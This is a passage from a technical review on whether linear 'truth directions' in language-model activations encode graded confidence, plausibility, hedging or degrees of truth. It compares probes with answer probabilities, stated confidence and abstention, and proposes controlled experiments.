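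The vectors carried over to new kinds of sentence. The training examples were physically impossible ("Someone baked a cake inside a freezer"). One test set included biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings, and another reversed the word order, as in "The laptop bought the teacher." In models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories tested. Sentence probability was systematically wrong when the nonsensical sentence contained the more closely related word. For example, "microscope" is more closely related to scientific research than "traveler" is, but only a traveler could fund it. The vectors still got these pairs right. Results for smaller models were mixed.

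Lepori and colleagues then compared the vectors with human judgments. They projected each sentence onto three of the vectors and fitted a logistic regression to predict what share of people would choose each category. They always tested it on a sentence they had left out of the fitting. These are some of their examples from Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model:

| "Someone is about to..." | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
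|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The regression learned from human shares, so we should expect some intermediate predictions. But it has only a few weights, and the vectors came from all-or-nothing labels in a different dataset. For "5 days" to get a score between "5 hours" and "5 years", the weighted sum of its projections has to lie between theirs. This is better evidence of graded structure than Miao and Ungar's result, because they trained their direction on intermediate values.

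The pattern held beyond these examples, which the researchers chose as illustrations. Across three datasets, the vectors generally predicted the human shares better than sentence probability, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or random directions. They were also better at predicting how much people disagreed about a sentence. The disagreement result matters more here, because a method that sorts only the clear cases can still correlate highly with the shares.

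Position along the probable–improbable vector also correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely each event was. This is weaker evidence of graded confidence than it seems, because the ratings cover the same sentences that produced the vector, and those sentences fall into separate categories by design. If position took only two values, one per category, and the average ratings were 6 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1 within each category, the correlation would still be 0.83. Only a correlation within a single category would show that position varies with likelihood by degree.

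### Whether the plausibility vectors are truth directions

"Someone chilled a drink using snow" is almost certainly true, since somebody has done it, and the same sentence with "ice" is also true. A reader should be highly confident in both, yet they are separated by the probable–improbable vector, which is the one that best matches rated likelihood. The improbable–impossible vector is closer to a contrast between true and false, but position along it correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, how easy the sentence is to imagine, and whether it is grammatical.

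Plausibility and truth also differ in principle. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that everything that has happened is plausible, but not every plausible event has happened. Plausibility doesn't follow the laws of probability either. In one of the paper's examples, a baby fitting in a shoebox counts as plausible, while a person fitting in one does not. Every baby is a person, so it is incoherent to be more confident that some baby fits in a shoebox than that some person does. A direction that put the sentence about the baby nearer the true end than the sentence about the person would be tracking plausibility.

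Surprising facts would give a simpler test of whether position reflects graded confidence or plausibility. For example, wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, which sounds unlikely. If a model has learned this fact, the sentence should fall far toward the true end if position reflects confidence, but further back if it reflects plausibility.

Lepori and colleagues did not compare their vectors with a truth direction trained on factual statements, so their results show that activations can encode graded plausibility linearly, but not that a truth direction encodes it. A single direction may not be enough to capture plausibility, since leaving out any one of the three vectors worsened predictions of people's choices among four options.

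The models seem to use these directions. When the researchers added a vector, multiplied by five, to the activations of Gemma-2-2B, its suggestions for completing "Someone fed the child with a" changed from "spoon" to "new song" or "smile", depending on the vector. They settled on one multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a smaller multiple has a smaller effect.

### Likely and unlikely text

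A sentence can also be probable as a string of words, regardless of whether it is true. If position encodes confidence, text probability should not affect position at a given level of confidence. Marks and Tegmark tested this in 2023 using text that makes no factual claim. They had LLaMA-13B generate passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They trained probes to distinguish the two endings, then tested them on true and false statements.

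The test works because truth and text probability are related very differently across their datasets. The table shows the correlations for LLaMA-2-70B.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and text probability |
|---|---|
| "The Spanish word '...' means '...'" | +0.95 |
| "The city of ... is in ..." | +0.85 |
| "The city of ... is not in ..." | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word '...' does not mean '...'" | −0.89 |

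If a truth direction measured only text probability, it would put the first group in nearly the right order and the last in nearly the reverse. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text behaved somewhat like this. They were accurate on affirmative Spanish sentences but worse than chance on some sets where text probability correlated negatively with truth. Training on city statements and their negations, however, improved accuracy on negated Spanish sentences, so text probability can't fully explain position.

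High classification accuracy doesn't rule out a partial effect of text probability on position. Suppose a model puts every true statement at +2 and every false one at −2, then adds 0.3 for each standard deviation that the text's probability is above average. A probe would still classify almost perfectly, but all the variation among the true statements would come from text probability, not confidence. Finding such an effect would require correlating position with text probability separately among true statements and among false ones, whereas Marks and Tegmark report accuracy.

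The control also has only two levels, and a 100th-choice token may be ungrammatical as well as improbable. It doesn't rule out other features that correlate with truth, either. Bao and colleagues think truth probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. In the recheck in *How High Is 0.6?*, probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance. The 0.07 means the smaller model's probe followed some feature whose relation to truth had reversed in the test statements.

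Marks and Tegmark also shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations along the mass-mean direction for likely text. On average, this moved the model's answers about false Spanish statements 70% of the way to its answers about true ones, compared with 85% for their most effective truth direction. They suggest that the +0.95 correlation between truth and text probability on these statements may be responsible. With a correlation that high, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

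### Partly true and borderline claims

Suppose half the boards of a fence are red and half are blue. Someone who has counted them knows that the claim "The fence is red" is about half true, and has nothing left to find out. Now suppose the fence is either all red or all blue, with even odds. Someone who hasn't seen it doesn't know whether the same claim is true, but could settle it by looking.

If position encodes confidence, the claim about the unseen fence belongs in the middle and the claim about the counted fence belongs at one end. The counted fence is certainly not red if a red fence has to be red all over, and certainly red if some red boards are enough, so only someone who doesn't know which standard applies has a reason to put that claim in the middle. If position encodes degree of truth instead, the claim about the counted fence belongs in the middle. The claim about the unseen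 fence then belongs at whichever end is correct, or has no definite position if the model can't tell.

Vague words make this harder to test. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) describes two ways to treat borderline cases such as the man of 178 cm mentioned earlier. In the first, he belongs to the set of tall people to some degree, such as 0.8. In the second, the word "tall" applies to him with some probability, given the evidence. The second view treats doubt about whether he is tall as uncertainty, so "A man of 178 cm is tall" could fall in the middle even if position encodes only confidence. The fence example is a better test because a researcher can state the standard.

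No published study appears to have measured where borderline claims, or claims that fact-checkers have labeled "half true" or "mostly true", fall on a truth direction. One reason is that researchers leave such claims out of their data. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) follows earlier work in limiting truth to simple, unambiguous statements that can be labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark took some of their statements from CommonClaim, a dataset in which people labeled each statement true, false or neither and their disagreements were recorded. They kept only the statements that everyone labeled true or everyone labeled false. Testing the statements they removed would take little work, although people can disagree because of ignorance or bad wording as well as vagueness.

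Fact-checkers' labels would have a similar problem. A "half true" rating often means that a claim is accurate but leaves out important context, and a model may never have encountered the claim. The claim's degree of truth and the model's uncertainty would then vary together.

Another of Marks and Tegmark's datasets contains partly true statements. Its 1,500 sentences have the form "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]". Each half is true with a probability of 0.71, so that half of the full sentences are true. About 83% of the false sentences therefore have exactly one true half. A model that is certain about both halves should place these sentences at the false end, alongside those with two false halves. If they fell in between, position would reflect how much of the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark report only overall accuracy on this set, which doesn't show where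 the half-true sentences fall.

A researcher could instead train a probe on degrees of truth, and it would probably work. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models that process both images and text, using ordered labels such as age groups. The rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the correct labels reached 0.938. But a probe trained on degrees of truth wouldn't show where intermediate cases fall along a direction trained only on clear truths and falsehoods.

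### Hedged claims

"It is probably the case that Riga is in Latvia" could get its position in at least three ways.

| What position reflects | Where hedged claims should fall |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the whole sentence | Nearer the ends than the same claims without "probably" |
| Confidence in the claim inside it | In the same places as without "probably" |
| The cautious wording | Nearer the middle, whether the claim is true or false |

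If a model is 70% sure of a claim, it should be nearly certain that the claim is probably true, which explains the first row. Researchers who compared only hedged claims with plain ones would find the hedged ones in the middle, and could mistake the pattern in the third row for graded confidence.

The only direct attempt found for this report is a student project, Fajardo's *An Inside Look Into How LLMs Fail to Express Complete Certainty*. It used Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe, a small neural network, on Mistral 7B. Fajardo trained the probes on plain statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "I am X% certain that" in front, where X was 0, 70, 90 or 100. Average accuracy was 51% to 55% for every layer and prefix, so the probes hardly worked on these sentences.

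Fajardo then trained new probes on statements with 24 other prefixes, 12 that affirmed the statement and 12 that denied it. At the best layer, accuracy was 51% for "0%" and about 55% for "70%", "90%" and "100%". The similar accuracies for the three higher percentages are not evidence against graded confidence, because all are close to chance and Fajardo does not report positions. For the same reasons, the experiment supports none of the three rows.

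Better evidence supports a separate direction for cautious wording. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia questions and used a larger model to score how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged the activations for the questions with the most hedged answers and subtracted the average for the questions with the least hedged answers. Adding the resulting direction made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less.

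Ji and colleagues also measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied when it answered the same question several times. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this variation and hedging was 0.59 on one set of questions, 0.38 on another and only 0.05 on a third. Hedging is therefore an unreliable guide to a model's uncertainty. If a truth direction partly overlaps with the hedging direction, adding "probably" to a statement could change its position along the truth direction without any change in the model's confidence. Ji and colleagues studied answers a model was about to give, so this possibility remains to be tested on statements a model reads.

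Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a similar separation in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Using a tool that breaks the model's computation into many small features, they identified 20 that lead it to use words such as "might" and "could". Suppressing these features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%. They then boosted them while the model answered some of Lepori and colleagues' questions about probable and improbable events. Answers about probable events became slightly less certain, and stronger boosts had no further effect, while answers about improbable events became less certain with each increase. Plausibility therefore affects how easily the model can be made to hedge, but it is distinct from hedging.

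Hedging words are also too imprecise to serve as a scale. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take such words to mean a higher probability when the event is common. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests whether models draw correct inferences from "probably", "might" and "must", but it examines their answers, not their activations.

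### Strength of evidence in medical claims

The closest thing to a direct test of graded claims comes from medicine. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) collected medical claims with four grades of supporting evidence and tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Strength of evidence differs from truth, because well-supported treatments sometimes turn out not to work. The collection includes 395 practices that were standard until a trial overturned them.

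In the full collection, evidence grade and truth are correlated. A direction trained to predict the grade also separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.842. Tayebi Arasteh then built a balanced set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, and the AUROC fell to 0.504, about chance. On this set, the rank correlation between position along a truth direction and evidence grade was 0.009.

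The graded reading also predicts a correlation near zero, so this result doesn't count against it. Suppose graded confidence puts strongly supported true claims at +2 and overturned ones at −2, and weakly supported claims at +1 if true and −1 if false. The average position is then zero at both grades, so position doesn't correlate with grade. The right test compares positions across grades among the true claims alone, or compares distances from zero. Tayebi Arasteh excludes comparisons within true or false claims because the grades come from different sources, so any difference could reflect writing style.

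There are other reasons for caution. The balanced set has only two grades, and a probe separated them almost perfectly (0.999), which suggests that it was detecting the source. Many of the grades in this set come from a rule of thumb. On a sample of 34 weakly supported claims, a truth probe reached only 0.585. In the full collection, a classifier that only counted words and word fragments predicted the grade better than any of the models' activations did. The grades also describe the state of medical research, which a model may not have learned.

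### A matched test of half-truth and doubt

A clean experiment would use two sets of prompts with nearly the same wording, both ending with "The fence is red." To vary the degree of truth while holding certainty fixed, the first set states how many of a fence's ten boards are red, from none to all, with the rest blue. The second set varies certainty instead. Someone picks one fence at random from ten, each painted a single color, and the text states how many of the ten are red.

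Suppose three of a fence's ten boards are red. The claim that the fence is red is then partly true, and nothing is in doubt. If the fence is instead picked at random from ten fences, three of which are red, the claim is simply true or false, and a reader should be 30% confident in it. If position along the truth direction encodes confidence, it should rise steadily with the number of red fences, but jump once enough boards are red for the fence to count as red. If position encodes degree of truth, it should rise steadily with the number of red boards. If it rises the same way in both sets of prompts, it may depend only on the number in the prompt. Prompts that give the same numbers and then reveal the color of the chosen fence would check for this.

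Two extra wordings would separate the cases further when five of the ten boards or fences are red:

| | "It is completely true that the fence is red" | "It is at least partly true that the fence is red" |
|---|---|---|
| Five of its ten boards are red | False end | True end |
| Chosen from ten fences, five of them red | Middle | Middle |

Changing the standard for calling a fence red can reverse the answer for a half-red fence, but it doesn't settle the color of an unseen one. If position encodes confidence, the claim about the half-red fence should move along the truth direction when the standard changes, while the claim about the unseen fence should stay near the middle. Changing the prompt can also rotate the truth direction, so each wording needs its own reference claims known to be true or false. The experiment should repeat the test with other objects and colors, and plot each claim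 separately, since an average near the middle could come from two distinct clusters.

Researchers would also have to check that the model understands the prompts as intended. A single probability is not enough, because a model might give 0.5 both for a half-true claim and for one that is equally likely to be true or false. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model rate truth, falsity and indeterminacy on three separate scales, which could distinguish the two. But a model's numerical ratings may be a poor check. Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of several boxes, without enough information to tell which. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

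## Whether position matches other measures of the model's confidence

To test whether position along a truth direction encodes graded confidence, researchers must compare it with another measure of the model's confidence. Several exist, but they often disagree, and position can correlate strongly with any of them even if it encodes only a true-or-false verdict. No published study seems to have run the full comparison for an ordinary truth direction. The closest evidence shows that activations contain a good deal of graded information about confidence, mostly along directions that researchers trained to find it.

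### Six measures of confidence

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token of an answer | The answer's length and wording |
| Probability of "true" | Show the model a claim, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True" | A tendency to agree |
| Agreement across samples | Ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer returns | The randomness setting |
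| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase | Habits of wording from training |
| Abstention | Let the model decline to answer | How strongly the prompt warns against errors |
| Resistance to challenge | Disagree with the model and record how far its answer shifts | A tendency to please the user |

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines the first measure as the product of the answer's token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. A length-normalized version takes the cube root of that product, which gives 0.71. Both numbers depend on how the answer could be worded as well as on how confident the model is in it, because a model that is certain of a city might split its probability between "NYC" and "New York City".

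The probability of "true" avoids that problem and applies directly to statements, so it is the most natural measure to compare with position. The other measures mostly apply to answers the model produces, so to use them a researcher has to turn "Riga is in Latvia" into "Which country is Riga in?" and look at how the model answers.

Probes differ in the same way. A truth probe scores a statement the model has read, whereas many recent probes predict whether an answer the model is about to give, or has just given, is right. The two scores can move in opposite directions. A model that is certain Riga is not in Estonia should place "Riga is in Estonia" far toward the false end, but it is also likely to answer a question about Riga correctly. Among false statements, position should therefore move toward the false end as the model becomes more confident in its verdict.

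The choice of measure matters because the measures are only loosely related. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that answer probability and stated confidence correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models they tested. If position correlated equally with both, neither correlation could be higher than about 0.8.

### Why true and false statements need separate tests

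Suppose a researcher measures the position of eight statements and asks the model how likely each is to be true.

| True statements: position | Probability of "true" | False statements: position | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| +2.5 | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| +1.5 | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0.2 |
| +2.5 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 0.2 |

The correlation across all eight statements is 0.96. Among the true statements it is exactly zero, because those at +1.5 have the same probabilities as those at +2.5, and it is also zero among the false ones. The overall correlation is high only because both measures separate true statements from false ones. A useful test has to compute the correlation within each group.

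Separating true statements from false ones isn't enough if the model makes mistakes. Suppose position takes only two values, +2 for "true" and −2 for "false", and the model wrongly rejects one true statement in ten. The nine it accepts are at +2 with a probability of 0.9, and the one it rejects is at −2 with a probability of 0.1. Position and probability then correlate perfectly among the true statements, although position isn't graded. Researchers therefore need to group statements by the model's verdict as well as by their actual truth, which makes four groups.

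A low correlation within a group can also be misleading. If the model gives every accepted true statement a probability between 0.97 and 0.99, its confidence barely varies, so the correlation could be low even if position does encode confidence. Each group needs statements with a wide range of confidence, and well-known facts about cities rarely provide that range.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why right and wrong answers should be analyzed separately. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged whether each of its answers was correct. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Across all answers, the answer's token probability predicted this verdict with an AUROC of 0.67. Among wrong answers alone, the AUROC was 0.48, about chance, so token probability could not identify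 which errors the model would notice. The overall figure came from the difference between right and wrong answers.

Stated confidence did better on the wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.74. A probe on the activation just after the answer reached at least 0.89. The researchers trained this probe to predict the model's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer was true or whether the model would succeed. Its score shows that activations can reveal how a model will assess an answer even when all the answers have the same truth value. A truth direction would have to pass the same kind of test.

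### Comparing probes with direct questions

Early comparisons measured accuracy more than degrees of confidence. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small and old by current standards. They asked each model questions directly and also trained a linear probe to judge whether a question paired with an answer was correct. The probe was more accurate on all three datasets, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 61.8% for direct questioning. On a set of factual claims, the scores were 71.0% and 50.4%.

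Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, except on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Such cases should be common if these gaps mean, as some earlier researchers had thought, that models encode the truth but output something else. More often, either the probe or the model had low confidence. For example, a model might give 0.9 to a wrong "yes" while the probe gives 0.55 to "no". The probe's answer counts as correct, but a probability so close to 0.5 is hardly evidence of hidden knowledge.

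Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. However, the probes were trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, asking it directly did better than the probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, and worse by 1.7 on the third. The probe's calibration may thus have come largely from the labels, in which case its score is a probability estimated from outside the model rather than the model's own confidence.

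Gekhman and colleagues found a larger gap in newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a linear probe that judged question-answer pairs. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe outperformed token probability and the probability of "true". Its relative advantage over the best output measure averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

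These results are strong evidence that activations contain information missing from the usual output measures. They are weaker evidence about degrees of confidence, because the method only compares answers to the same question. A probe could rank the right author above every wrong one for each book and still not show which books the model is unsure about. The probe was also trained on questions about the same four relations as the test questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, so it could have learned what correct answers of those kinds look like.

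The advantage also depends on the output measure. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method as the mass-mean probe, averaging the differences between right and wrong answers to 50 questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, position along this direction separated right from wrong answers to science questions with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for token probability. The paper did not compare position with the usual multiple-choice method, in which the model sees the options and chooses a letter. Using the direction to pick among answers the model had generated to trivia questions slightly lowered accuracy, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

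Right and wrong answers were much less separated along the direction than true and false simple statements are. Their average positions differed by only about 0.7 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped in a single hump. That shape is consistent with a graded signal, but a weak probe would produce it just as easily.

### Predicting the model's own success

Probes that predict success have a similar problem with the baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations improve a classifier that already has the output-based signals. On multiple-choice questions, it reports AUROC gains of 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for the Qwen model, leaving little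 room for improvement.

Other recent comparisons found probes and output-based measures close in performance. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe predicted whether a coding model's attempts were correct with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the probability of the generated code. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that the better method depended on the metric. Probes matched or beat output-based confidence before recalibration. After recalibration, the output measures generally had lower calibration error, though a linear probe still had the best Brier score.

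A probe trained to predict whether the model's answers are correct may also learn which questions are hard without detecting any doubt in the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based on features of the prompt, including the question's category. Activations improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over all the questions and reduced it by 2.5 on obscure ones, both within the noise. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which the model need not represent. By contrast, the model's own computation produces its decision to refuse or to make something up.

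The best evidence for a graded signal of success is still Miao and Ungar's probe, described earlier, which predicted the share of correct answers in 50 attempts. On test questions, it explained 55% of the variation (R² = 0.55). Some of that comes from the simple difference between right and wrong answers, whose positions were 1.88 standard deviations apart. In two groups of equal size, a gap that large would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.68 between position and correctness. The reported correlation is higher, at 0.80, so position probably reflects some finer differences too, but the correlation within each group would be needed to measure them.

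Stated confidence was easier to predict, with an R² of 0.85. Miao and Ungar found that its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for accuracy. This does not quite prove that the two signals are unrelated, since activations can vary together along two perpendicular directions. Still, a position that closely matched one signal would probably be a poor guide to the other.

The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with directions computed as the difference between high and low averages, as in the mass-mean method. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the confidence and accuracy directions had a cosine of up to +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Comparing position with stated confidence could therefore give opposite results under two reasonable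 prompts.

### Confidence before an answer and the choice to abstain

Abstention has an advantage over stated confidence because it shows whether a model's confidence affects its behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to decline, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for not answering. They could then test whether confidence measured in the first round predicted abstention in the second.

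Confidence predicted abstention in all four models. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier answer probability, corrected for overconfidence, predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily relevant text could be found. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. The chance of abstaining changed gradually around that point, which shows that a yes-or-no choice can depend on a graded quantity.

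The researchers could read activations only in Gemma 3 27B. They trained linear probes on the last token before the answer, after the options had appeared. These probes predicted the model's confidence, explaining 58% of the variation in its answer probability and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the probes explained almost none of the variation in either measure.

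The first of these results is not very surprising, because the model calculates its answer probabilities from the activations at that token, so the information has to be there in some form. Stated confidence is a better test, because the model gave it in a separate run after seeing its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues also found that each probe explained much more than the other confidence measure could, which suggests that confidence has more than one component at this point.

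Correctness was much harder to predict. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for answer probability. After the researchers controlled for the two confidence measures, the remaining correctness signal predicted abstention at chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Abstention therefore seems to depend on the model's confidence rather than on hidden information about whether its answer is right.

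This supports the idea that models have graded confidence, but not that a truth direction encodes it, because the probes were trained to predict continuous confidence values. A direct test would be to train a mass-mean probe on plain true and false statements, apply it to the statements corresponding to these questions, and check whether the statements nearer the middle match the questions on which the model abstains.

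### Four measures over the course of a conversation

Measures that agree on one set of answers may disagree when the conversation continues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was right. He then froze the probe's weights and applied it to the model's next answer after the user had replied. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B and 200 questions. In the table, "pushback" means that the user called the answer wrong and suggested an incorrect one.

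| Measure | AUROC for first answers | AUROC after pushback | Average change when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 | −0.10 |
| Answer-token probability, length-normalized | 0.85 | 0.63 | +0.14 |
| Frozen probe | 0.85 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 |

Three of the measures had almost equal AUROCs on the first answers, so they separated right from wrong answers about equally well, but this does not show that they measure the same thing. When the user simply asked again, two of them rose, the probability of "true" barely changed, and stated confidence fell.

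The 81 answers that stayed wrong after the user asked again are especially informative because they all have the same truth value. When Tran tested the probe on questions it had not trained on, its average score for these answers rose by 0.32. Tran takes this as evidence that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. A measure of confidence could also behave this way, since a model may become surer of a wrong answer by repeating it. But the probability of "true" hardly changed for these answers, so the case for growing confidence depends on which measure one trusts. Within this group, changes in the probe's score were also only weakly related to changes in token probability.

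The rise on wrong answers replicated on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. It was smaller and uncertain for Qwen2-7B, and the change was negative for Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Tran's two original predictions had failed, and he presents this part as exploratory. The disagreement among measures was more general than the rise and also appeared in other models, though in different patterns.

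### How well a belief holds up

Dies and colleagues compare the strength of a belief with its stability. Their probe gives each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither, and they count a statement as believed if "true" is the most probable. They then put other claims, none of which the model rejects, in front of the believed statement, as in "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Paris is in France", and apply a second probe to the whole sentence. The stability of a belief is the share of these claims that leave its score above a threshold, which they set at the lowest score among the model's beliefs.

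Among statements the probe classed as believed, strength explained a median of 39% to 47% of the variation in stability. The gap between accepted and rejected statements can't explain this result, because the comparison includes only believed statements. That makes it closer to a test within one group than most of the other evidence. For believed statements, the exact score carries information beyond the verdict.

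Some of that relationship could arise without any graded confidence, though. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each added claim shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A belief with a score of 0.9 would almost never fall below the threshold, while one with a score of 0.55 would about 31% of the time. The first belief would look more stable just because it started further from the threshold. Both quantities also come from the same kind of probe, so they may share errors.

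Some of the remaining variation was shared across models. Dies and colleagues found that in 99% of model pairs, the two models tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable or fragile for their score. The typical correlation was modest, at 0.23 to 0.31, and they note that shared features of the statements or the method could contribute to it.

They then compared stability with the models' behavior. They matched beliefs with nearly the same probe score but different stability, had the model answer "True" or "False", and challenged it three times. They measured resistance by how much the probability of the model's first answer changed from one challenge to the next. On average, this probability changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was small, typically about 0.01 to 0.03, and its 95% confidence interval included zero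 in 24 combinations.

Two beliefs with the same score can therefore differ in how well they withstand disagreement, although the evidence for any single model is often weak. Because the researchers matched the scores, the experiment doesn't test whether beliefs with higher scores resist challenge better, the comparison most relevant to graded confidence. When they repeated the work with a mass-mean probe, the link with behavior was less consistent and the probabilities were less coherent.

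### When the measure of confidence has two peaks

Even a perfect measure of a model's confidence might produce few intermediate values. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 963 | 48.2% |
| One to nine | 308 | 15.4% |
| None | 729 | 36.5% |

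About 84.6% of the questions were therefore at one extreme or the other. If position along a truth direction matched this measure, most statements based on these questions would fall near the ends. A histogram of randomly chosen statements would then have two peaks under the graded reading as well as the verdict reading, so it could not be used to decide between them.

Even the extreme groups are mixed. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly will get ten out of ten about 35% of the time, so the top group contains some questions that the model would sometimes answer incorrectly. Cacioli also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to 0.7. This makes the most probable answers more common than they would be under the model's unadjusted probabilities. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first appears in about 88% of samples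 at that setting.

The bottom group is ambiguous in a different way. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may be very confident, while one that gives ten different wrong answers is probably guessing. Both score zero because the count measures correctness, not agreement. Miao and Ungar's share of correct answers has the same problem. To measure confidence, a researcher would have to count how often each answer appears, whether or not it is right.

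Stated confidence can be even more two-peaked. Before further training, Gemma 3 4B stated nearly the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Cacioli then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of its sampled answers were correct, using eleven levels from 5% to 95%. On 1,000 new questions, the model stated 5% for 494 answers, 95% for 498, and almost never a level in between. The answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. A smoothly varying position would correlate imperfectly with these stated confidences even if it exactly represented the model's chances of being right.

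A fair test should therefore choose statements by the model's measured confidence in them before looking at position. The 308 intermediate questions would be a good starting point, since each could supply one true statement and one false statement based on the model's most common wrong answer. If the resulting 616 statements split evenly by truth and by the model's verdict, each of the four groups would have about 150. That would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 within a group at least four times out of five, if the researcher samples enough answers to each question to measure the model's confidence accurately.

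## Familiarity, salience and vector length as rival explanations

Even if position rises with the model's confidence among true statements, it could encode another property that correlates with confidence. A model is usually most confident about facts that appear often in its training text, and the names in those facts also tend to produce longer activation vectors. Familiarity, vector length and the salience of other features could each put a statement far along the truth direction without the model being certain of it.

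Familiarity, salience or vector length can affect a statement's position along the truth direction in two ways. It can shift true and false statements toward the same end, so that a falsehood about Paris looks truer than one about an obscure village. Or it can stretch positions, moving true statements further toward the true end and false ones further toward the false end. Stretching is harder to detect because graded confidence would do the same, and because it doesn't affect how well a probe classifies statements.

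### Vector length and angle

If the truth direction has length 1, the position of an activation x is:

position = ‖x‖ cos α − c

Here ‖x‖ is the activation's norm, α is the angle between the activation and the truth direction, and c is the projection of the zero point. Suppose c is 0, and two true statements have activations with norms of 10 and 20 and the same cosine of 0.3 with the truth direction. Their positions are 3 and 6, and their truth scores are 0.953 and 0.998. The second statement looks more certain only because its vector is twice as long. Two false statements with the same norms and a cosine of −0.3 would be at −3 and −6, so when c is 0, a longer vector at the same angle is further from zero on either side.

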